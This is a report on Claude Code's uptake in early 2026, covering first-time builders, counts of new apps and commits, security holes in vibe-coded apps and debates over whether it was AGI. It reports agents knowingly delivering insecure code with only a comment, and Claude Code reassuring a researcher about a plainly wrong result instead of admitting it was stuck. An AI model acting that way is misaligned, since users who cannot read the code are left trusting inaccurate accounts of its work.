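Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had built websites as a student but came to feel that web design was out of his reach. He describes in his Platformer article *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer* how he asked Claude Code for a bold, slightly dramatic personal site with hints of pixel art. He had a working prototype within a couple of minutes. Over the next hour he asked in plain English for an animated loading screen, a Spotify playlist, and sections that fetch his latest columns and podcast episodes. Then he put the site online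 for free and cancelled a Squarespace account that cost him almost $200 a year.

A week later, in Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, Newton reported that the agent had exported 818 editions of his newsletter and set up a way to ask questions about them. He had wanted this for nearly five years, and it took less than half an hour. He wrote that he didn't understand the code at all and wasn't certain it mattered. About a year earlier, his podcast co-host Kevin Roose, who isn't a programmer either, had vibe-coded an app to help Newton maintain his hot tub, but Newton gave up on it within days.

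Newton disclosed in both columns that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. His boyfriend had also installed Claude Code for him. Other first-time builders had no such help. Anthropic's *How a non-technical project manager built and shipped a stress management app* (2026) profiles Kostiantyn Vlasenko, who had never written a line of code. His app, Respiro, was in the App Store just over a month after he started.

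### The hackathon winners

In May, Boris Cherny said that the winners of a recent Anthropic hackathon, a contest to build software in a few days, included a doctor, an electrician and a carpenter, and that most of them had no programming experience, according to 虎嗅's *Claude Code负责人谈爆发式增长背后的80倍需求与Agent革命* (2026). The profiles in Anthropic's *Meet the winners of the Built with Opus 4.7 Claude Code hackathon* (2026) only partly match his account. The doctor had become a software engineer. The electrician was presumably Alexis Chapellier, who had spent years repairing electronics and had already created a software platform for repair shops. The carpenter seems to be Benjamin Torralbo, a 20-year-old from Chile who had no programming experience and had worked alongside his father, a master carpenter. His web app uses photos of a damaged house to estimate what is wrong and what the repair should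 cost.

Mike Brown, a personal injury lawyer, won an earlier hackathon with CrossBeam, which helps builders correct rejected applications for housing permits in California. "I didn't even read a line of code," he said in Anthropic's *Meet the winners of our Built with Opus 4.6 Claude Code hackathon* (2026). Cities later began trying out CrossBeam, according to Anthropic's *Listen first. Then, keep thinking* (2026). Anthropic said four of the five winners were not professional developers, but one of the four, a cardiologist, had been building healthcare software for 20 years.

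These people show what is possible, but their results are not typical. More than 13,000 people applied for the 500 places in that first contest, according to SHACK15, the venue that hosted the final.

### Terminal, price and judgement

The terminal was the first obstacle for many newcomers. Cherny said that before Cowork came out, people were opening a terminal for the first time just to use Claude Code. Jon McBee, a professional engineer who won second place in the first hackathon, thought the terminal was unsuitable for his 12-year-old daughter and built her an interface with blocks that snap together. Newton also needed a GitHub account and had to give Claude permission to use his browser. Adding a blog to his site took half a day because Claude worked slowly in the browser and asked for approval at every step.

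The price mattered less, but a year of the $20-a-month Pro plan cost $240, more than Newton had paid Squarespace. He would save money only if he cancelled the plan or also used Claude for other things.

Checking whether the software was right was harder. Newton could see and correct the strange choices Claude made on his website, but he would not notice if a search of his archive missed a column.

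Torralbo dealt with this by recording his father's verdicts on 12 real repair cases and scoring the app against them. When he added a file of his father's knowledge, including local woods, prices and common mistakes, the score rose from 74% to 81%. He didn't need to know how to code to run this test because it measured carpentry, but it could not show whether a stranger could read his users' data.

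### A program for one user

Axios made the case for Claude Code in January, calling an easy coding tool a game changer for the 99% of people who had always depended on other people's software. Companies write a program only if enough customers want it, so a need that only one person has, such as a search tool for Newton's 818 newsletters, usually goes unmet.

When someone asked whether the people spending thousands on Claude Code had shipped anything of note, deepfates replied that they no longer had to. According to this "market of one" argument, a program for one user doesn't have to cope with a million others, run without interruption or attract buyers, so much of what makes commercial software expensive is unnecessary.

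Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the costs on each side. They had organisations in mind, but the comparison works for one person too. Leaving out some smaller terms, building is cheaper than buying over T months if

B + V + T(h + m) + F < T × p

Here B is the cost of building the program, V the cost of checking it, h and m the monthly costs of hosting and upkeep, F the expected cost of failures, and p the monthly price of the product it replaces. For Newton's website, B was about an hour plus a share of the subscription, h was zero and p was about $16. The replacement also needs only the functions its user needs, so someone who pays for a professional image editor just to crop pictures can replace it with a far smaller program.

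Coding agents clearly reduce B, but Malo and colleagues treat the agents' effect on the other costs as an open question. The main objections to the democratisation argument concern V, m and F. Axios itself warned that turning a prototype into a secure product often still takes a real programmer. Someone who can't read code will also struggle to check it. The software still needs upkeep, too. Newton's page draws on Bluesky and Spotify, and if either service changes how it works, he has to notice the fault and get it repaired.

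How much this matters depends on who is harmed when the program fails. *Cosplaying as a webdev with Claude Code in January 2026* (2026) is by a data engineer who was happy to let Claude build a personal website because any failure would affect nobody else. The same engineer would not submit any code at work without being able to explain it. The argument for personal software is strong when only its maker uses it, but much weaker once other people enter their passwords into it.

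### Counting new apps and websites

The App Store gives the clearest sign that more people were making software, or that the same people were making more. The number of new apps per year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to The Information. It then rose sharply. The figures below are estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower. The half-year figure comes from a New York Times report summarised in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026).

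| Period | New apps in the App Store | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 600,000 | up 30% |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | up 84% |
| January to June 2026 | about 560,000 | doubled |

Another firm, Appfigures, put the first-quarter rise at 60%, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026). The article advised treating such estimates very cautiously, but both firms found a big increase.

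It is less clear how much of this growth Opus 4.5 caused. New iOS apps were already up 60% in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*. Opus 4.5 came out only a week before that month began, so if most people took as long as Vlasenko did, many of the December apps must have been started before its release. The further acceleration in 2026 fits the timing of the surge better, but newer models and rival tools were also available by then.

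The new apps did not bring many new users. TechSpot (2026) reported that App Store downloads rose by 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026. Worldwide app downloads grew by just 0.1% in the third quarter, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces but no rise in total use.

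That is bad news for anyone hoping to sell an app, but it does little to weaken the market-of-one argument. An app that three members of a family use every day adds only three downloads, and Newton's archive tool adds none because it isn't in any store.

Websites are harder to count, so people usually count domain names instead. Pootlepress (2026) describes a widely shared Financial Times chart that showed new websites up 35%, and traces its data to a quarterly report on domain registrations. In that report, the total number of registered domains was 386.9 million at the end of 2025, up 6.2% in a year. SIDN's *Global Domain Report 2026* (2026) gives almost the same total but growth of only 2.2%. New registrations show the timing better, because the total also depends on how many old names lapse. In a monthly tally by the data company WhoisFreaks (2026), new .com names rose 13% in January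 2026 and fell 21% in February. Allowing for the short month, the daily rate in February was about the same as in December, so the January rise is weak evidence of a Claude Code effect.

So domain names show no lasting jump that winter. Counting them would miss many new sites anyway, because a site can use a free address or, as Newton's did, replace an older one.

Publishing has also grown on PyPI, where programmers release components, called packages, for the language Python. According to Malo and colleagues, the number of new packages grew 1% a year between the release of ChatGPT and early 2025, and 23% a year after that. But few beginners publish Python packages, and the change again began before Opus 4.5.

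### Who the makers are

None of these counts shows whether the makers could program. TechSpot attributed the App Store surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience, but gave no figures. Professionals releasing four apps a year instead of one would produce the same increase. Cherny said that much of Claude Code's use came from people who were not engineers, but he also gave no figure. Lovable, a service for making apps by describing them, reported more than eight million users by early 2026, but that total doesn't separate beginners from programmers.

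There seems to be no good survey of how many non-programmers use coding agents. The closest is a McKinsey survey of organisations from May and June 2026, cited by Malo and colleagues, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the functions with coding agents. The question didn't cover who built them, how much money the organisation saved, or whether the result worked. The builder may have been an accountant in an accountancy firm, but many of these organisations employ programmers.

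### Moltbook

The best-documented security failure came at the end of January at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a single line of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz looked at the site as ordinary visitors would and within minutes had full access to its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million exposed access tokens, each of which would let a stranger take over an agent's account, as well as private messages and 35,000 email addresses. Some of the messages contained keys to people's OpenAI accounts.

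The cause was one missing setting in Supabase, the database service where Moltbook kept its data. Moltbook's web pages contained a Supabase key that anyone could read, which is normal and safe if the owner has switched on rules about which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone could use the key to access the whole database, although the site looked and worked just as it would have with them.

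Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and the last security hole was closed a little over three hours later, after several rounds of fixes. After the first round, the researchers could still edit anyone's posts, and they then found another table with 29,000 email addresses.

Wiz sells security products, but it showed that the flaw was real by changing a live post. Its report gives no evidence that criminals took anything, but a second researcher had found the flaw independently, so others could have found it too. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that his team had seen the same flaw in many other vibe-coded apps.

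Schlicht is not a clear example of a beginner. He is the chief executive of the technology company Octane AI, according to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*, and he said he had a vision for the technical architecture. A lawyer or a carpenter would have been even less likely to ask about database rules.

### Security holes in 200 apps

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied how common such failures are. They searched GitHub for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable and kept the 9,041 apps where an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. Of these, 984 were web apps live on the internet, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random. AI agents searched the code for security holes, and two of the researchers then checked each likely one by hand.

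Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed security hole, and there were 1,186 holes in total. About two thirds were of high or critical severity. In one app, the login code contained a note to add the password check later, but nobody added it. In another, the agent saved backups of the database, assuming the user would keep them private, and the user uploaded them to a public GitHub page. The most common cause, behind 55% of the holes, was a rule that the user hadn't mentioned and the agent hadn't applied, such as scrambling passwords before storing them.

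The study had no comparison group of similar apps written by people, so it can't show that vibe coding is less secure than ordinary programming done in a hurry. It also covers only public code and doesn't record whether the makers could program. But 91% is a very high rate for software that is already online.

Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations in which 70 of the holes had arisen and gave agents the same tasks with different instructions and different models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

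| Setup | How often the hole came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert | 25.7% |
| Same, asking for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same, with a security skill installed | 11.9% |
| Same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Same, with a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The researchers chose tasks that had already gone wrong, so 25.7% is not the general rate at which agents create security holes. The differences between the rows are more useful. They are fairly encouraging for beginners, because anyone can ask for production-ready code, and doing so removed more than half of the failures. Detailed instructions did worst, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement about security.

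But no setup removed every security hole, and the stronger model was no safer than the ordinary one. In about a fifth of the runs where a hole came back, the agent had identified the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A programmer might act on a comment in the code, but Mike Brown would never have seen it because he didn't read any of his code.

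Many of these apps may also get little upkeep. Half of the 9,041 apps received their last change within about eight days of their first. Some were probably still new when the researchers collected them, and a finished personal tool may not need changes. But an app that stores other people's data needs upkeep, because the outside components it relies on will need security updates.

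## The claim that Claude Code was artificial general intelligence

Some people took the new ease of making software as evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the White House on AI in 2025, wrote on X that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was "basically AGI". He reasoned that anyone could now get custom software made fairly reliably and with reasonable assurance of its quality.

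Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), a consensus formed on parts of X in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived, and the immediate cause was Claude Code. These commentators were excited because they saw Claude Code as a general system that was improving at almost any work people do on a computer, rather than a tool that only made programmers faster.

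### Three definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a demanding standard, because a system has to be better than people at most kinds of paid work with little supervision. The charter doesn't say whether physical jobs count. Its definition leaves out abilities that have no clear price, such as comforting a friend.

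*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), defines several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. It rates a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of non-physical tasks. "Emerging AGI" is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, so its code has to be at least as good as a typical programmer's. Higher levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. A general system must also be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it.

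In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI matched most earlier ideas of AGI, but placed the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at the 99th percentile. A system could therefore be AGI by most earlier definitions and still fall far short of OpenAI's.

A month before Opus 4.5 came out, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test based on human psychology. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. The test covers ten abilities, taken from a widely used theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for solving unfamiliar problems, 4 for visual processing, and 0 for storing long-term memories. In a typical memory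 question, the AI has to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before.

### The case that AGI had arrived

Dean Ball's argument depends on an unstated step, presumably that software can do much of the work people do on computers, so an agent that can write any program on request can do that work too. For example, an agent that would make mistakes if it added up 300 bank statements itself can write a script that adds them correctly. This is a good reason to think a coding agent is useful far beyond programming. But a program cannot do everything an office worker does, and Ball's "reasonable assurances of quality" was optimistic for people who can't read code. Deng and colleagues later found security holes in 91% of the AI-made web apps they checked.

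Ball was more careful in *Among the Agents*, a January essay in Hyperdimensional. He wrote that coding agents, including OpenAI's and Google's, met "some definitions" of AGI, though he singled out Claude Code with Opus 4.5. He also observed that the world was mostly unchanged, which he explained by saying that AGI is closer to the beginning of the story of AI than to its end.

Jackson Kernion, who had worked at Anthropic for more than four years, wrote on 26 December that Opus 4.5 was "as much AGI as I ever hoped for". SmarterX (2026), a company that teaches businesses about AI, reports that he answered sceptics the next day by saying that Claude Code wrote arbitrary software, reliably fixed its errors and perfectly followed any instruction. Many users would have disputed "reliably" and "perfectly", and Kernion worked for the company that sold the product. He was also judging the model against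 his own hopes, which no outsider can check.

The developer McKay Wrigley made a narrower claim when he called Claude Code with Opus 4.5 "agi for devs". In *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5*, written after about two weeks of use, he called the model clearly the best for code and for agents, and was surprised that so few people were treating its release as a major moment. Taken literally, AGI for one profession is a contradiction, but the phrase describes well a kind of system that Morris and colleagues allow for, one that reaches a high level on some tasks and a lower one overall.

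In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 7 January, the novelist Robin Sloan argued that AGI had already arrived, though nobody would ever know exactly when. Sloan emphasised the word "general", arguing that earlier landmark systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, were all trained for a particular purpose, while language models turned out to be useful for a vast range of things. This argument gives no special role to Claude Code. Two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, had made much the same case in 2023 about GPT-4 and other models of that time. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough, because a system that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't yet good enough at it to count.

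### Sequoia's definition

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published the boldest version of the claim in January. *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and lists three requirements: knowledge, the ability to reason, and the ability to keep trying until something works. According to the essay, models had the knowledge by the time of ChatGPT in 2022, gained the ability to reason with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and became able to keep trying in the few weeks before it was published, when Claude Code and other coding agents crossed a threshold.

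The essay gives the example of a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, finds that job titles don't show who is good, and turns to videos of conference talks. It compares the speakers with their Twitter accounts, looks for people who have been posting less and may be unhappy at work, and rules out one who has just changed jobs. After 31 minutes, it has one candidate and a draft email to her.

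The agent in this story changes its approach when a search fails, which older chatbots rarely did. But the essay doesn't report whether the candidate was interested or any good, and the founder can't easily tell whether the agent missed someone better. A failing test would show a programmer that the agent was wrong, whereas the founder might find out only after hiring the wrong person.

Sequoia's definition also sets no threshold for how much a system must be able to figure out. Claude Code could already figure some things out in February 2025, so the definition can't show that AGI arrived ten months later. In its essay, Sequoia conceded that agents still invent facts, lose track of their work and confidently take the wrong approach. It estimated that they could work reliably for about 30 minutes, close to METR's 80% time horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, and expected them to manage a full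 day's work by 2028. People would not usually consider an employee generally competent if they were reliable for only half an hour at a time.

Sequoia Capital wrote that "we are investors" and that it had no authority to propose a technical definition. The firm makes money by backing startups, and its essay urged founders to build agents and sell their work. The essay also thanked several people at AI companies for reviewing drafts, including Ben Mann of Anthropic and Noam Brown of OpenAI. The definition suits someone deciding which products can be sold, though none of this makes the argument wrong.

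### A hundred times the context

Doug O'Laughlin, a semiconductor analyst, thought Claude Code was not yet AGI. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes him as saying that Claude would be AGI with 100 times the context window and speed. Lambert thought the first tenfold increase in both was possible by the end of 2026.

Opus 4.5 could take in 200,000 tokens, so a hundredfold increase would mean 20 million, or roughly 15 million words. An agent that used 200,000 tokens every working day could keep about five months of work in its context window without compaction. But at Opus 4.5's prices, each step that read the full window would cost $100, or $10 if Anthropic had stored the text from the previous step. The price would have to fall a long way before this was practical for ordinary work.

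Hendrycks and colleagues would object to relying on long context windows even if they were free. They call them a workaround that hides a missing ability, because the model only rereads a record of its experience and isn't changed by it. They argue that this overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that real long-term memory might need a part of the model that keeps adjusting as the model works.

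Lambert saw the beginnings of something like learning in CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions. When Claude makes a mistake, the user can add a reminder so that later sessions avoid it. With such notes, Claude might pass some of the memory tests that GPT-5 failed, such as recalling an address or a preferred layout for a balance sheet. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. An experienced shopkeeper can often tell that a supplier's offer is suspicious, but may struggle to write down how. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that developers' instruction files raised success rates only slightly, if at all.

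O'Laughlin and Hendrycks disagree about whether a large enough record of experience can replace learning from that experience. Nobody could settle this in January 2026 because no one had a version of Claude with a context window large enough to hold such a record.

### "Minimum viable" AGI

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3. A little over two weeks later, a programmer announced on a forum for AI alignment researchers that AGI had arrived. The programmer tried to recall what they would have expected of AGI in 2018, before GPT-2, and listed four abilities: thinking (including in new ways), making plans, achieving goals, and being flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can".

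The writer thought the first three were hard to deny and only the fourth was open to debate, since Claude could not make a peanut butter sandwich. They blamed this more on the lack of a suitable harness and robot than on the model. They acknowledged that the new models lacked continuous learning and full perception, which many people had expected AGI to have. They therefore called the models "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to count as AGI.

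Using criteria from 2018 is a reasonable way to avoid changing the standard as models improve, but the writer reconstructed them eight years later, with the new models in mind. The claim also depends heavily on the word "attempt", because Claude could attempt almost any task that involves text, and so could ChatGPT in 2023. Competent AGI has to do most of those tasks as well as a typical skilled adult.

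One reader replied that the models still couldn't do many kinds of mental work. The previous year's Opus 4 had seemed to plan and monitor itself well when coding, but became confused in situations even slightly outside its usual work. The reader thought such models had skills that supported one another in programming but helped little elsewhere, and doubted that Opus 4.6 would be good enough outside code and mathematics. The reader also thought abstract fields with poor feedback were a better test than sandwiches.

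The uses of Claude Code in January partly support this. It helped people with email, expenses and research, so its abilities were not confined to code. But it did best where the result could be checked against a file, a total or an existing dataset. Its worst mistake in Hall's study of postal voting was missing a change in California's rules, which no automatic check would have caught.

### Marcus and his colleagues

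In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the best-known academic claim that AGI had arrived, though it was about language models in general, not Claude Code. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they rank the evidence in three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because few people reach it either.

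Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied within weeks in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reprints Capraro's summary of their objections. He wrote that people who say AGI has arrived have changed its meaning from robustness and reliability to success on benchmarks. He also wrote that benchmarks don't show whether a system can handle novelty, and that the same answer can be reached in very different ways.

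To support the last point, they cite an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the text explicitly mentioned the uncertainty.

Morris and colleagues would reject this as a general argument, because they define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. But the experiment still counts by their standard, because misplaced confidence is something a system does. Noam Brown saw the same fault in January, when Claude Code reassured him about a plainly wrong result from his poker solver instead of stopping to ask for help.

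Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that current systems depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct them. That was true of most of the impressive reports from January. Jaana Dogan's toy version relied on her team's earlier ideas, and Brown's solver relied on his expertise. Defenders could fairly answer that companies review the work of human programmers too, but a good colleague usually admits to being stuck, which neither Claude Code nor Codex had done for Brown.

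Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and 2023 research on how many tasks AI could do. Both predate Claude Code. Even a correct figure for January 2026 would measure how much companies used AI, which may lag years behind what AI can do.

In April 2026, after Claude Code's source code had leaked, Marcus praised it in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. A post of his that traeai republished called it "still not AGI but biggest advance since GPT-4". He credited its success to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules written by programmers. His main evidence was a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which uses long chains of if-then rules to determine what to do.

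The file shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional programming, but not that this programming is what made the agent more capable. METR found that Opus 4.5 did not have a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's own harnesses, one of which is very simple. Marcus's argument is stronger when applied to the programs the agent runs, such as compilers and tests. These follow exact rules and give the model corrections that it could not reliably produce by itself.

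### Opus 4.5 under each definition

The verdicts below apply the definitions to what users and researchers reported about Opus 4.5. Only Sequoia gave a verdict of its own.

| Definition | What it requires | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most paid work, with little supervision | No |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging AGI | At least matching an unskilled person across many non-physical tasks | Yes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
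| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and learning new skills | Probably not, though perhaps in much programming |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points across ten abilities | No, about 75 at most |
| Sequoia Capital | Being able to figure things out | Yes, but there is no pass mark |

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 75 for Opus 4.5 is an upper limit worked out from their scoring. Opus 4.5 accepted text and images and produced only text, so it could not earn the 10 points for hearing and speech, the 3 for making images or the 2 for remembering sounds. It would score 75 if it also got 0 out of 10 for long-term memory, as both OpenAI models did, and full marks for everything else.

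Some of those lost points, such as those for keeping a musical beat, have little to do with office work. Missing memory matters much more, but the total score can hide it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging for this reason. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would make the result zero if any score were zero.

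Opus 4.5 would also have failed other proposed tests. Morris and colleagues describe one by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The agents that ran real businesses later in 2026 started with far less and mostly lost it. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks, including writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Users of Claude Code often produced far more than 10,000 lines, but the code had bugs.

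Competent AGI is the uncertain entry in the table, and a better test might have changed it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, finds that existing measures don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Without such comparisons, no one can say with confidence how well a model performs relative to the median accountant or lawyer.

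### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests address the objection that models do well only on familiar material. The early versions are visual puzzles designed so that memorised answers don't help. Opus 4.5 solved 80% of the first version at $1.47 per task, according to DeepLearning.AI's news item *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 54% in December 2025 to 98% by April 2026, according to the technology company IntuitionLabs.

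ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive environments. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported at launch that people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

This result is the clearest evidence against the claims of January and February. Models had improved since then, so Opus 4.5 is unlikely to have done better. Working out an unfamiliar game is close to what Sequoia meant by figuring things out, and people with no special training could do it. The test removes the advantages a coding agent gets from working in a familiar programming language, training on millions of similar programs and receiving error messages in plain words.

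The gap closed within eight months. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result ARC Prize verified. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

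The difference of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores raises the old question of how much of a system's performance comes from its harness. The 100% is a better indication of what the best available system can do, while the 70.3% is closer to what Marcus and his colleagues mean by generality, because it reflects how a model performs without a setup prepared for it. Both scores are far above those from March, so the weakness was real but temporary. Even a perfect score covers only one kind of reasoning, and the test doesn't measure whether a model still remembers the next day what it has learned.

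### Whether the term was still useful

The reader on the alignment forum who doubted that Opus 4.6 was AGI thought AI had reached a stage where the term no longer drew a useful distinction, because models had a fairly complete set of skills but in different fields from people. They also worried that announcing AGI too early would leave the public underwhelmed and less willing to listen to later warnings. They preferred to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, which they found alarming regardless of the label.

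Dan Hendrycks had taken a similar view before he helped to define AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called the term "not very useful" and saw no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, since abilities arrive at different times. They wanted governments to watch for AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, do expert-level virology or conduct AI research by itself. A model could have one of these dangerous abilities without qualifying as AGI, for example because it can't fold clothes.

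OpenAI also gave the term less prominence. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published that spring focused more on the present and less on a future AGI than the 2018 charter did.

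## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early 2026

The traffic figures quoted in January 2026 gave little indication of how many people were using Claude Code. Olson reported that Claude's total web audience in December had more than doubled from a year earlier, according to the research firm Similarweb. Daily visitors on desktop computers were up 12% so far in January compared with December, according to Sensor Tower. Opus 4.5 was available for only the last few weeks of the year covered by the first comparison. The second covers the right weeks, but part of the 12% may be people returning to work after late December. Both figures also count website visits, which programmers don't need to make when they run Claude Code in a terminal.

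Anthropic's own figures show a much bigger change. In a funding announcement on 12 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that weekly Claude Code users had doubled since 1 January, but didn't say how many there were. Claude Code's run-rate revenue had also more than doubled since the start of the year, to over $2.5 billion, about 18% of Anthropic's total of $14 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year, so Claude Code was bringing in about $200 million a month. Businesses accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue, and business subscriptions had quadrupled in six weeks.

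Doubled revenue is better evidence than enthusiastic posts because people were paying, though a company raising money chooses which figures to publish. Investors put in $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Less than three weeks earlier, Nolan had reported plans for a $10 billion round at $350 billion. The investors included Sequoia Capital, which had announced in January that AGI had arrived.

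### Counting Claude's commits on GitHub

The most quoted measure of Claude Code's reach came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. On 5 February, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) wrote in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* that Claude Code authored 4% of public GitHub commits. They expected it to exceed 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. Anthropic repeated the 4% figure in its funding announcement and added that the share had doubled in a month.

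Such counts are possible because Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to the description of each commit it saves. Anyone can search public commits for that line and divide the number of matches by the total number of commits. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected almost 7.8 million commits containing the line, from 185,517 authors over 13 months. It then discarded 1.6 million that had no identifiable author, most of them from bots or merges that combine several commits into one.

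A separate count by the developer Paul Kinlan roughly agrees with SemiAnalysis. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* puts Claude Code's share of public commits at 0.7% in the last days of September 2025 and 4.5% in the week of 16 March 2026. Over the same period, public commits rose from 27.7 million to 57.8 million a week. Claude's signed commits account for only 2.4 million of that 30 million increase. Some of the rest probably came from agents that left no signature, but nobody can tell how many.

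The measure misses all private code, which includes most of what companies write. It also misses any commit whose author removed the signature, and merging several commits into one can delete it. Codex doesn't add a signature to the work it does from the command line, and autocomplete and code pasted from a chatbot don't leave one either. Each commit counts once, whether it changes one line or ten thousand, and a weekend experiment counts as much as a repair to a program that millions of people use. The signature also doesn't show how much of the code a person wrote.

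The surge came later when only important software is counted. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined the projects behind the open-source components that other programs depend on most. Claude Code's signature appeared on 97 commits there in December, 325 in January, 753 in February and 2,037 in March. The number of projects involved rose from 39 to 190. January's increase was large, but the numbers kept climbing after the holidays, and March was the first full month with both Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. The measured share of AI use depends heavily on which projects are counted. In the first half of 2026, signs of AI use of any kind appeared on 4.1% of commits in this collection, but on only about 1% in 15 large projects that another analyst had picked.

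The forecast of 20% of commits looks far too high. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted about 3 million commits signed by Claude Code in a week in late October. That would be about 5% of all commits even if the total had not grown since March. In a sample of 1,805 recent pull requests, 19.4% carried Claude Code's mark, but that share isn't directly comparable with the forecast because a pull request usually bundles several commits.

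Some other counts are too rough to support many conclusions. LangPop's *The AI coding tool index* (2026) estimated 4.1 million signed commits for the last week of July but only 9.4 million for the whole month, an average of about 2.1 million a week. GitHub's search returns approximate totals, and LangPop got 9.5 million and then 11 million from the same search within seconds.

### What developers used at work

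Surveys avoid the problem of unsigned work. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software and sells AI tools, asked professional developers in January which AI tools they used. The figures below come from that survey, as reproduced by VibeCodeHQ and, for Codex, gu-log's *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work* (2026).

| Tool | Had heard of it | Used it at work |
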